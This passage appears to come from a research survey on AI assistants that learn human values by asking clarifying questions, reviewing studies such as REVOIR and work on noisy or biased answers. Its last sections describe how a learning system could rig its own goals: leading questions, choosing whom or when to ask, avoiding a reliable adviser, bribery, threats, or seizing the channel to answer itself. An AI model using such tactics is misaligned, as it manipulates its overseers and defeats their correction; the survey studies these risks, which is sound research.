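*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a system called REVOIR, which treats a conversation as an assistance game. The state of the game includes everything either side has said, and the hidden part of the reward is a description in words of what the user wants. The user and the system both gain when the task goes well, and both lose a little for every message the user has to read or write.

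At each turn a language model proposes several descriptions of the user's intent and scores how well each fits the conversation. It drafts an action and estimates how good it would be under each description. It also drafts several questions, imagines the user's reply under each description, and estimates how good its action would be after that reply. It asks the best question only if:

(average value of acting after the reply) − (cost of the question and the reply) > value of acting now

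This is a value-of-information calculation that uses sampled descriptions instead of a fixed list. REVOIR also accounts for users who correct mistakes without being asked. Suppose the assistant attaches the draft budget, and the manager checks every email before it goes out. Nine times in ten, the manager correctly keeps the budget if it isn't confidential or removes it if it is. Attaching it is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.52, the same as asking Q2, so asking would only add a message. If emails go straight to the client, the assistant gets no correction and should ask.

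One test of REVOIR used 2,000 questions with several possible readings. A language model played the user, and it was different from the user model inside REVOIR so that the system couldn't simply predict its own replies. People checked the simulation but didn't take part in the conversations. They agreed with 72 of 89 simulated decisions about whether to accept an answer, and with the automatic scoring of answer quality in 41 of 57 cases.

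With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, two other methods based on uncertainty gave answers nearly as correct as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. One of them was a version of REVOIR that used information gain. In a further test with a smaller model, where the user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR needed the fewest questions and corrections in total.

Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low", and extra effort improved its answers only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the model spends the extra effort composing an answer rather than working out whether it has understood the question.

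In the other test, an agent prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". The table combines the results for new users and for users whose preferences the developers had set aside for training.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| REVOIR, with other users' preferences as examples | 56–59% |
| REVOIR, without examples | 50–52% |
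| A model trained to ask clarifying questions | 44% |

REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the trained model. Without examples, it satisfied about as many preferences as an agent that always asked, which needed 11 times as many questions. With examples, REVOIR came out about six points ahead of that agent. Choosing questions carefully therefore saved the user much effort, but most of the gain in satisfied preferences came from the examples, which showed what other people tend to want.

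REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and in the kitchen task it had to ask all its questions before starting to cook. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that testing with real users is an important next step.

### Can a model learn to ask?

Systems like BED-LLM and REVOIR call a language model many times before each question. A model trained to ask good questions directly would need less computation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) trained one using a small program, rather than another language model, as the teacher. The program holds explicit probabilities, updates them after each answer and asks the question with the highest information gain. The researchers recorded it solving practice puzzles, then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to reproduce both its questions and a written summary of its beliefs.

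The model faced three kinds of puzzle. In one, it could ask 18 questions to work out how three hidden logic circuits behave. In another, it asked a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommended one of 40 other films. In the third, it had to find a secret word among 40 possibilities.

| Result | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three circuits correct | 0% | 92.7% | 100% |
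| Recommended the user's favourite film | 3.2% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average attempts to find the word | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The written beliefs were essential in two of the puzzles. A model trained to copy only the teacher's questions recommended the favourite film 8.5% of the time and needed 19 attempts to find the word. In the film task, its questions had gathered much of the information it needed, but it couldn't turn the answers into a good recommendation. Copying the questions was enough in the circuit puzzle, because the answers there are pieces of the solution.

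The trained model did not learn a general skill, however. Li and colleagues trained models on two of the puzzles and tested them on the third, in all three combinations. The trained models did about as well as untrained ones, and in one combination there were signs that training had made them worse. An earlier study reported that models trained to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions could apply what they learned to new kinds of recommendation, but those models didn't have to choose their own questions.

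The failure to transfer is discouraging for value learning, where new ambiguous terms keep turning up. The teacher also needs a list of hypotheses and an answer model for every new task, and a designer has neither for a word like "confidential". The experiment used one training run for each condition and a program in place of a user, so further experiments might not find the same failure.

### Better questions or more questions?

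Li and colleagues separated the effect of asking better questions from the effect of asking more of them by training a second set of models on a teacher that asked random questions but was otherwise the same. With the same number of questions, models that copied the random teacher solved 50% of the circuit puzzles, and those that copied the information-gain teacher solved 92%. In the film task, the figures were 18% and 35%.

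Asking more questions can partly make up for asking poor ones. When Choudhury and colleagues extended their game to 50 questions, BED-LLM stayed ahead throughout, but the other methods narrowed the gap. A person may not be willing to answer that many questions.

For agents that use software tools, extra questions can do harm. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, the clarifier, to watch an agent handle customer requests about retail orders and airline bookings. After each action the clarifier can ask the customer something or stay silent. In training, it receives this reward for a question:

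reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] / length of the goal

Here "goal" is a written statement of what the customer actually wants, and P is the probability the clarifier assigns to that text. A question earns a positive reward if the answer makes the goal easier to predict. Asking nothing earns zero, so the clarifier does better to stay silent than to ask a question whose answer makes the goal harder to predict. The simulated customer gave details only in reply to specific questions. A more helpful customer would have let the clarifier earn rewards with vague questions.

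| Clarifier | Tasks completed, average of five agents | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 0 |
| Larger model without this training | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Small trained model | 27.3% | 1.2 |

The untrained clarifier asked twice as many questions, but the agents did no better than they did without any. In a separate test, as the researchers raised the limit on questions per task, the success rate rose from about 15% to more than 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that a long exchange of questions distracts the agent from the details that matter.

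The gain of 3.7 points is modest, and one of the two test sets had only 50 tasks, so each task there counted for two points. The fact that all five agents improved is more convincing. At least one of them, Qwen3-8B, seldom failed because it misunderstood the customer. Its success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18% when the researchers gave it the customer's full goal at the start, and to 17.8% with the trained clarifier.

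### Does a model ask when it is unsure?

Anthropic and OpenAI recommend in their guidelines that models ask clarifying questions, but these questions help only if a model can tell when it has probably misunderstood.

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple game. A model sees three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one of them, such as "Bottom left is bright pink," and has to pick the right grid. The researchers first had each model answer five times and measured its confidence by how often its answers agreed. They then ran the game again and told the model to ask a question if it was uncertain.

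| Model | Accuracy without questions | How often it asked | First-run accuracy on the rounds where it later asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 13% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 24% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 0% | – |

GPT-5-mini mostly asked at sensible times. It asked in 6% of the easy rounds and 17% of the harder ones, and it tended to ask where it had earlier gone wrong. The larger Qwen model asked about as often in easy rounds as in hard ones, and was no less accurate than usual in the rounds where it asked. On a much larger set of rounds, though, it asked somewhat more often where it had been wrong. The smaller Qwen model got nearly half the rounds wrong and never asked.

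One of the researchers then answered all 116 of the larger Qwen model's questions. She judged only 42% of them relevant to the task. Many were like "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?", which doesn't specify what was unclear, and she answered these with a fuller description. The model got 90 of the 116 rounds right before hearing her answers and 86 afterwards, though it became slightly more confident. This is the only one of these studies in which a real person answered a model's questions.

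A model may also be unsure for a reason that a question can't fix. An agent shopping for a shirt might report low confidence because the customer hasn't mentioned a size, or because hundreds of shirts fit the request. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has the agent report at each step both its confidence in its next action and, on a scale from 0 to 1, how incomplete the request seems. The agent asks for clarification if the incompleteness score is at least 0.5.

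To test this, Matsnev deleted details from half the tasks in two collections, one about online shopping and one about household chores. "Put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The measure was F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the agent catches most of the incomplete requests and rarely asks about complete ones. Across five language models, reporting two numbers instead of a single confidence raised F1 by an average of about 0.28.

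However, the same instructions produced very different results depending on the model and the task. GPT-5.1 caught 48% of the incomplete household requests, and 94% of its queries there were justified. In the shopping tasks, it caught 11%, and only 27% of its queries were justified. GLM-4.7, another language model, caught 83% of the incomplete shopping requests. A developer who tested only one model or one kind of task could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the method works.

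The agents also completed slightly fewer tasks (27.0%) than agents that reported one number (28.6%), though the difference is small enough that some of it may be chance. These averages include three collections of ordinary tasks, where the researcher had deleted nothing and there was less to gain by asking. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent most of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task itself.

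Matsnev's "user" was a script that revealed the full original request as soon as the agent asked for clarification. The agent didn't have to write a question, so the experiment tested whether it knew when to ask, not what to ask. Ali and colleagues' results suggest that a model can fail at either.

### Task details and values

Suppose the office has two clients named Smith and gets an email from one of them. "Which Smith is this?" is a question about a task detail. The manager knows the answer, which matters only for that email. "Does 'confidential' cover people's home numbers?" is closer to a question about a value. The manager may never have thought about it, and the answer affects thousands of files.

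Nearly all the questions in these experiments are of the first kind, about animals, programs, missing shirt sizes, airline bookings and coloured grids. Four of the eight studies include questions closer to values, about taste in films (Choudhury and colleagues, and Li and colleagues), choice of products (Piriyakulkij and colleagues) and household preferences (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues). No system in these studies asks what a word like "harm" should cover, or what to do when two things the supervisor cares about conflict.

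The mathematics is the same for both kinds of question, so the methods might carry over. But the experiments are easier than the real problem because each simulated user had a written profile, a target product or a set of hidden numbers. The right answer therefore existed before the system asked, and the researchers could check the final result against it. A manager who has never considered merger memos has no such answer in advance.

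The kitchen test comes closest to asking about values, because a preference like "use non-dairy milk" applies to many meals. But that preference could reflect taste, an allergy or a belief about the treatment of animals. An agent can pour oat milk without knowing the reason, but it would need to find out the reason before deciding whether to add an egg.

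## What if the answers are mistaken or shaped by the question?

A real manager may misread a question, or have no view until somebody asks. The office assistant's answer model assumes only that each answer has an independent one-in-ten chance of being mistaken, so other kinds of mistake can leave the assistant confident in a wrong conclusion.

### The same mistake three times

Suppose the firm's real rule is P, so the staff phone list is confidential. The assistant asks Q1, and the manager, who is thinking of a list of public switchboard numbers, says no. To be safe, the assistant asks twice more, and the manager says no both times for the same reason.

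The second and third answers only repeated the first. If the assistant counts all three as one answer, P and N together have a probability of 10%. If it counts them as three independent answers, it multiplies the probability of S by 0.9 three times and the probabilities of P and N by 0.1 three times, which leaves P and N with 0.14% between them.

A better answer model includes both kinds of mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the manager has misread Q1, which reverses every answer, and a 5.6% chance of a fresh slip each time. A single answer is still wrong one time in ten. Three "no" answers now leave P and N with 5%, and so would a hundred, because repetition can rule out slips but not a misreading. (Yudkowsky's AI reaches a similar cap when it suspects that its programmers are deluded.)

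Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a general version of this for people and AI models that check data labels. If the checkers share a lasting bias, such as a preference for longer responses, a system that treats their judgments as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. The paper's own system jointly estimates whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is at work, so it can detect when another check would give the same result either way and get a new label instead. In tests where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this reduced expected loss by only 4.65% on average compared with estimating the two separately. The method hasn't been tested on questions about values.

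The office assistant can get the equivalent of a fresh label by rewording its question, for example "The staff phone list has no stamp and includes home numbers. Should I keep it inside the firm?" Suppose this clears up the misreading and the manager says yes. If the assistant had counted the earlier answers as one answer, P and N go from 10% back to 50%. If it had counted them as three, P and N reach only 1.2%, and the assistant is still almost certain that the list can go out.

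### Wrong models of how people choose

The assistant can also misjudge how often the manager makes mistakes. Suppose the manager has a β of 1 and answers correctly 73% of the time, but the assistant assumes a β of 5, which would mean correct answers more than 99% of the time. A mistaken "no" to Q1 should leave P and N with 27%, but the assistant gives them 0.7%. Since this manager is wrong more than a quarter of the time, the assistant would often be nearly certain of something false.

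Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β from test questions, the remedy described earlier, also helps with some systematic errors, which the exponential model doesn't describe. In simulations, a fitted β improved learning from people who were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments, but not from people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about their chances. In a test with seven real people, the fitted β helped when they gave demonstrations through awkward controls. It made little difference to comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly.

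How accurate does the model of the person have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic theorem and an optimistic one. The pessimistic theorem is that an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof depends on a contrived person, who departs from the model at exactly the actions the system happens to observe. The optimistic theorem excludes such people and gives a limit:

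expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × gap between real and assumed behaviour

The gap measures how differently the real person and the model behave, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c is larger when choices distinguish more sharply between reward functions. The main condition rules out certain reversals. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must not lead them to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues admit that even a simple navigation problem can break this condition. Still, in tests on grid worlds and a moon-landing game, which included data from real players, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the inferred reward.

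This is reassuring about small errors, but misreading a question causes a large one. The assistant expects the right answer to Q1 nine times in ten, but a manager who has misread it gives the wrong answer almost every time. *Human irrationality* (2021) also gives a reason to worry about larger errors. When a robot used the standard exponential model for people who were irrational in other ways, the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A robot that assumes the person can see both concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

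A more ambitious remedy is to infer a person's biases along with their goals. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) built an assistant that infers both from how a person responds to its advice. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a stock of products, it did better than an assistant that ignored biases. But they cite earlier work showing that a bias can't always be told apart from a preference by behaviour alone. A manager who keeps saying that files aren't confidential may be reading too quickly, or may really mean S.

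### When no candidate meaning fits

The merger memos raised a different problem, because the real rule wasn't on the assistant's list. After five correct answers from the manager, the assistant gave N a probability of 0.77. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that a robot should estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains what a person does, and learn less when none of them fits. If the office assistant chose the β that best fitted all five answers together, it would choose zero, which treats each answer as a coin toss. The probabilities of S, P and N would then go back to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

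This prevents false confidence in N, but the assistant now treats a careful manager as unreliable. The robotics method has the same limitation, because it can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of the person. It can also treat a missing hypothesis as a little noise when one of the wrong hypotheses fits fairly well. Still, experiments with people and a real robot arm showed that the method helps a robot notice when it can't explain what a person is doing. The office assistant could respond to the same warning by asking the manager an open question.

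A wrong model also affects which questions a system asks. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out that a system seeking information uses its model both to choose a question and to interpret the answer. In their example, a system searches for two hidden objects by measuring signals at different places. When some measurements are corrupted, the standard method searches in the wrong places and fails to locate both objects. Their version gives less weight to readings far from the model's predictions, both when updating its beliefs and when choosing where to measure next. In their tests, it did about as well as the standard method when the model was right and usually better when the model was wrong.

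Discounting surprising answers is risky when the questions are about values, because one from the manager may be a correction the assistant needs rather than a mistake. It would be safer for the assistant to ask again in different words before discounting the answer.

It may also help to ask some questions at random. In simulations, *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) found that three established methods of choosing informative questions sometimes did worse than random choice. The paper's own method still outperformed random choice even with a wrong model, so careful selection can still help. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) suggests making selection safer by choosing questions that resemble the cases the system will later face.

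### Supervisors who are still learning what they want

So far the manager has known the right answer, even when they failed to give it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who is still learning it. A bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs are unknown. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option in each round, and the robot chooses that option or another. The person experiences the payoff, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

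If the person already knew the best option and suggested it more often than any other, the robot could follow the most common suggestion. Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy can fail permanently when the person is still learning which option is best. For example, a person might be choosing between a familiar restaurant that is always decent and a new one that is better on average but has a bad day on the first visit. The person suggests the familiar one from then on. The robot takes this as a preference and keeps going there, so neither of them finds out that the new restaurant is better.

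Their remedy is for the robot to keep trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise to follow the person's most common suggestion. In the long run, the pair will then choose the best option almost all the time, if the person most often suggests whatever has worked best so far.

Chan and colleagues also trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner choose among four options over 50 rounds. The table shows how much the robot changed the total payoff, compared with leaving the learner alone.

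| How the person learns | Robot models the learning correctly | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually suggests whatever has worked best so far | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Repeats an option that has just paid off, otherwise switches | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| Suggests each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Favours options that could turn out to be very good | +2.4 | +1.3 |
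| Follows a nearly optimal plan | −0.7 | −1.5 |

In four cases out of five, people did worse with a robot that assumed they already knew what they wanted than with no robot. The person who switched options after every failure gained the most from good help, although this strategy is a poor one for someone on their own. The robot could always tell from that person's next suggestion whether the last option had paid off. These results are a good argument for modelling how people learn, but the robots in the middle column had been told how each person learned. Robots trained for the wrong kind of learner sometimes did harm, and nobody knows which kind a given manager is.

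In the first week, the office manager may never have seen what happens when a phone list leaks. The assistant could treat the manager's early answers as provisional and ask again once the manager has more experience.

Early answers can also mislead the choice of later questions. With choices in mind such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose moral preferences changed after the first few questions. Some simplified their rule, some made it more complicated, and some replaced it. When only a few features of each case mattered, a Bayesian method of choosing questions recovered and soon did better than random questions. When there were many features and the change was drastic, its questions were no better than random ones, or worse, because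 it had chosen them using answers the person no longer agreed with. Keswani and colleagues therefore advise designers to find out how stable people's preferences are before relying on active learning. They couldn't measure this themselves because their study involved no real people.

### What is an answer evidence of?

Psychologists have long argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of reporting one they already had. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group had the same choice, described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or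 there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. Later studies have repeated the result, though often with a smaller effect.

Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. In American surveys that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of people said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The office assistant could similarly ask "May I send the phone list?" or "Should I stop the phone list from going out?" Both questions are about the same decision, but a manager with no settled view might say no to both.

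The assistant could include the question's wording in its answer model and estimate how likely each answer is for each meaning and each way of asking. This would correct for a bias in how managers report what they mean. But it still assumes that the manager means something before the assistant asks. If the question helped create the value, the answer may not be evidence of anything the manager meant beforehand.

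A constructive reply is that the answer then shows what the manager thinks on reflection, which is worth more than an unconsidered reaction. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) takes roughly this view. It notes that questionnaires often produce incomplete, hypothetical answers that don't match what people do, and that some values emerge only in concrete situations. It proposes that AI systems help people reflect by asking about particular choices, such as why someone supported a certain proposal, and help them discuss their values with others. In an office, the manager also has the authority to decide what "confidential" covers, so an answer can settle the rule even if there was none before.

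A sceptic would reply that someone has to choose the examples, their order and the words. Two careful conversations could lead the same manager to opposite rules, and the manager might be equally happy with either. The answer would then be evidence about the conversation as much as about the manager. Authority doesn't remove this worry, because a manager can make a rule official and still have made it only because of how the assistant asked. (The next section considers a system that chooses its words to get a particular answer.)

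Researchers could test this disagreement by giving similar people different wordings and examples, letting them reflect, and checking whether their answers move closer together. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* proposes guided reflection but doesn't test it. Until somebody does, the assistant could word important questions in two ways. If the answers agree, the wording probably didn't determine them. If they conflict, the assistant should show the manager both instead of choosing one.

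### When a question makes people check less

A question can also change how people treat what comes after it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or renting an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the others received it straight away. Each person worked through three scenarios: one where the recommendation met every stated requirement, and two where it broke one.

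The errors were unrelated to the answers people had just given. In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock within a week, and the assistant asks whether they would rather install it themselves. A flawed recommendation is a lock that fits that preference but takes two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
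| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant. People who had answered questions were also more satisfied, but they didn't report more trust in the assistant. The hardest errors for them to catch were in parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with such an error, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere, and pointed out the error 23% of the time rather than 37%.

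The questions didn't make people much worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The gap in acceptance between the two was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. People accepted more of both, which is harmless if the assistant is nearly always right. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because people had answered questions or because the recommendations then matched their preferences. The participants had little at stake and might have checked more carefully if their own money had been involved.

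The result weakens user correction, an important safeguard for value learners. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' REVOIR asks fewer questions when it predicts that the user will correct its mistakes, but a user who has just answered a question may be less likely to correct the next mistake. A user's acceptance of a recommendation is also weak evidence that it was correct. In this experiment, people accepted correct recommendations only about one and a half times as often as flawed ones, with or without questions.

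Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant could state which requirements it has checked, run extra checks on the parts it asked about, or prompt the user to compare the result with their requirements. They haven't tested any of these ideas. The extra checks look most promising because they don't depend on the user's attention.

### When supervisors disagree

Many systems have more than one supervisor. Suppose one manager means S and another means N, and both answer Q1 and Q2 correctly for their own meaning. The first answers no to both questions and the second answers yes to both. If the assistant treats all four answers as coming from one person, S, P and N each fit exactly two of them. The probabilities therefore stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the assistant learns nothing even though each manager followed a clear and consistent rule.

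The office assistant would do better to keep separate probabilities for each manager, but first it needs to know whether they really disagree or one of them has made a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to find out, which it applies to a task about how the meanings of two sentences are related. Annotators gave labels with reasons, then read everybody's labels and reasons, including their own, and judged whether each was valid. They stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 original label-and-reason pairs and withdrew the other 11%, so they didn't regard most of the variation as mistakes. The office assistant could likewise show both managers the two rules and the reasons for them, and ask whether each still stands by their own. This method hasn't been tested on questions about values.

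If the disagreement is real, the assistant has to decide how to handle it. Training on the majority answer is simple and preserves some sign of the disagreement. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found that models trained only on majority labels were less confident about the cases that had divided the annotators. But low confidence doesn't show who disagrees or why. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* recommends finding several consensuses when people fall into groups, because a single one may represent nobody. For the office, that could mean one rule for each department. A file that belongs to both departments would still need a decision, and keeping it inside the firm until the managers have talked would be easier to reverse than sending it out.

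Combining answers also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the assistant asks two managers how strict it should be, from 0 to 10, and takes the average. One manager says 0. The other wants 5 and can get it by saying 10.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to several people with different rewards. The machine maximises some combination of their rewards while each person cares about their own, so people may have a reason to mislead it. They apply a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Suppose people care little about the demonstrations themselves compared with what the machine does afterwards, and the machine doesn't choose at random. For everyone to have a best strategy regardless of what the others do, the machine must either limit itself to two possible outcomes or let one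 person decide.

If the managers vote on whether to send one particular file, and the majority decides, there are only two possible outcomes and nobody gains by lying. But if the assistant also uses the votes as evidence about thousands of other files, there are many possible outcomes, and a manager may vote with those files in mind. This problem with treating answers as evidence doesn't arise when the assistant has only one supervisor.

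To discourage lying, Fickinger and colleagues propose having the machine watch people choose among several options and live with the results of their own choices. The longer this lasts, the more people lose by repeatedly choosing something they don't want. In a small voting example with three people and three options, people could gain by misleading the machine in fewer cases when they demonstrated their preferences than when they announced them, a difference of one-ninth of all possible cases. But the machine serves individuals instead of the group while it watches, and the researchers studied only simple settings, without real people.

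Answering a question takes almost no effort, so in this respect answers are weaker evidence than demonstrations. The assistant could narrow the gap by making each answer create a little work for the person who gives it. For example, a manager who declares a kind of file confidential might have to handle clients' requests for it personally.

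## Can a system steer its own goals through the questions it asks?

So far, the office assistant has chosen its questions for what the answers would teach it, but it could also choose a question because it expects a convenient answer. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how its designers connected answers to its goal, since an answer can either reveal what the goal already was or set it.

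Suppose again that a client asks for the draft budget. The assistant can ask Q2 in neutral words, and the manager will answer correctly 90% of the time. Or it can ask, "It's only a draft, so I can send it, can't I?" Suppose the manager is busy and agrees 95% of the time, regardless of what they mean by "confidential".

If the assistant treats answers as evidence, it learns nothing from the leading question, because the manager is equally likely to agree under S, P and N. The probability that the budget is confidential stays at 0.2, so the assistant withholds the file, as it would have without asking.

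Now suppose the designers took a shortcut and told the assistant that a file is confidential if and only if the manager says it is. Permission then makes a file safe to send by definition, so the assistant expects to gain 1 whenever it gets permission.

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of permission | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Value if answers are evidence | 0.52 | 0 |
| Value as the shortcut design counts it | 0.74 | 0.95 |
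| Real value of what the shortcut design does | 0.52 | −1.14 |

The shortcut design asks the leading question. It never sends a file without permission, but judged by what the manager means, it does worse than an assistant that never asks questions or sends files.

### Goals that turn into proxies

Yudkowsky warned about this kind of design in 2001. A designer can easily build a system whose goals have numbers attached that rise and fall when the programmers type certain sentences. The designer may call these numbers probabilities, but the system would behave the same way if they were merely the strengths of its goals. Yudkowsky expected the final goals of such a system to become "mere proxies for whichever events or signals can adjust" them, so the AI would gain by controlling those signals.

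He illustrates the danger with a dialogue. A programmer tries to correct an AI that has misunderstood its goal by telling it what its goals should look like. The AI concludes that its real goal must be the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, and offers to rewire the programmer's brain to maximize it. When the programmer objects, the AI replies that the rewiring will remove the objection too.

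In the design Yudkowsky prefers, a sentence that programmers type counts as evidence only because their knowledge caused it. An AI that had pressured a programmer into typing a sentence would know that the pressure had caused it, and would learn nothing from it.

### Choosing whom to ask, and when

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong explains why learning values differs from learning facts. An agent learning values already has some, and these affect what it is willing to learn and how it learns. He calls the result motivated value selection.

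He also lists ways in which a system that learns by asking could get the answers it prefers, most of which require neither force nor false statements. It could choose whom to ask each question, or wait until people were tired. It could use ambiguous words, leading questions or carefully chosen hypothetical cases. For example, people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. A system that has to generalise from simple examples could therefore present whichever case leads to the rule it prefers. In the extreme, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

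Forbidding any action that shifts the expected probability of a goal blocked the simpler failures in Armstrong's "cake or death" example. He found that this isn't enough. Suppose an agent thinks two goals are equally likely to be right. It can make three of the easier thing or one of the harder, and will learn which is which before it has to act. It plans to make three of the easier thing, which has a 50% chance of being the right one, so it expects a value of 1.5. A reliable adviser is ready to say, "The right goal is the harder one." The agent would then make one of the right thing, for a value of 1, so it avoids the adviser. The rule doesn't prevent this, because the advice wouldn't shift the expected probability of either goal while the agent doesn't know which is harder.

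Armstrong's stronger condition requires the expected probabilities to also stay fixed given any particular fact, such as which thing is easy to make. He says it isn't clear how to design an agent that meets this condition, and that it may be too strong to be useful.

His other proposal is to make the agent indifferent to changes in its goal. When the goal changes from u to v, the agent's score becomes:

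v − (expected v after the change) + (expected u if the goal had stayed the same)

The agent expects to score exactly as well with any new goal as it would have with the old one, so it gains nothing by steering or blocking the change. This would remove the shortcut assistant's reason to ask leading questions, but also any special reason to find out what its goal should be. Designers could add such a reason, but Armstrong notes that the agent would then no longer be indifferent. An indifferent agent would also give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

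### A child asks a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turned these worries into definitions. In its main example, a child is choosing between becoming a banker and a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine.

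The child's rule for learning is the same throughout, but its effect depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on which career is a coin toss | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
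| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the learner can change the expected result through its actions. In the bottom row, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask, and will ask the mother because 10 is more than 1. The child learns nothing from the conversation, even though it looks like a request for advice.

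A process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't affect. Everything the learner does and sees then matters only as evidence about those facts. For a goal R, a history h of actions and observations, and possible worlds w:

P(R | h) = sum over every world w of P(R | w) × P(w | h)

This holds when the parents are sure to agree. Either both would say banker or both would say doctor, and the child can find out which by asking either parent.

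When the parents' answers are independent, the expected result is the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child can't be learning a fixed fact about the world. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor." A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right goal, so banking must be right in every world that fits her answer, including this one. By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father, medicine must be the right goal in this world too. They can't both be the right goal, so in this world the child's choice of parent determines the goal.

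Riggable learners can also do things that are bad for every goal they might have. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. The child in the bottom row still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never takes a course that is certain to be worse for all its possible goals. They also prove that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the goals makes the best policy take such a course.

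They also mention an algorithm that has an incentive to tell a user a secret password while supposedly asking for it, because it indirectly earns a reward when the user enters the password correctly. An office assistant that asked, "You'd say no to that, wouldn't you?" would similarly be supplying the answer it was asking for.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. In another example from the same paper, an agent plays a game of chess as White if a coin lands heads and as Black if it lands tails. Its goal is for White to win after heads and for Black to win after tails. Before the toss, the agent may swap these goals but not the sides, so that its goal would be for its opponent to win.

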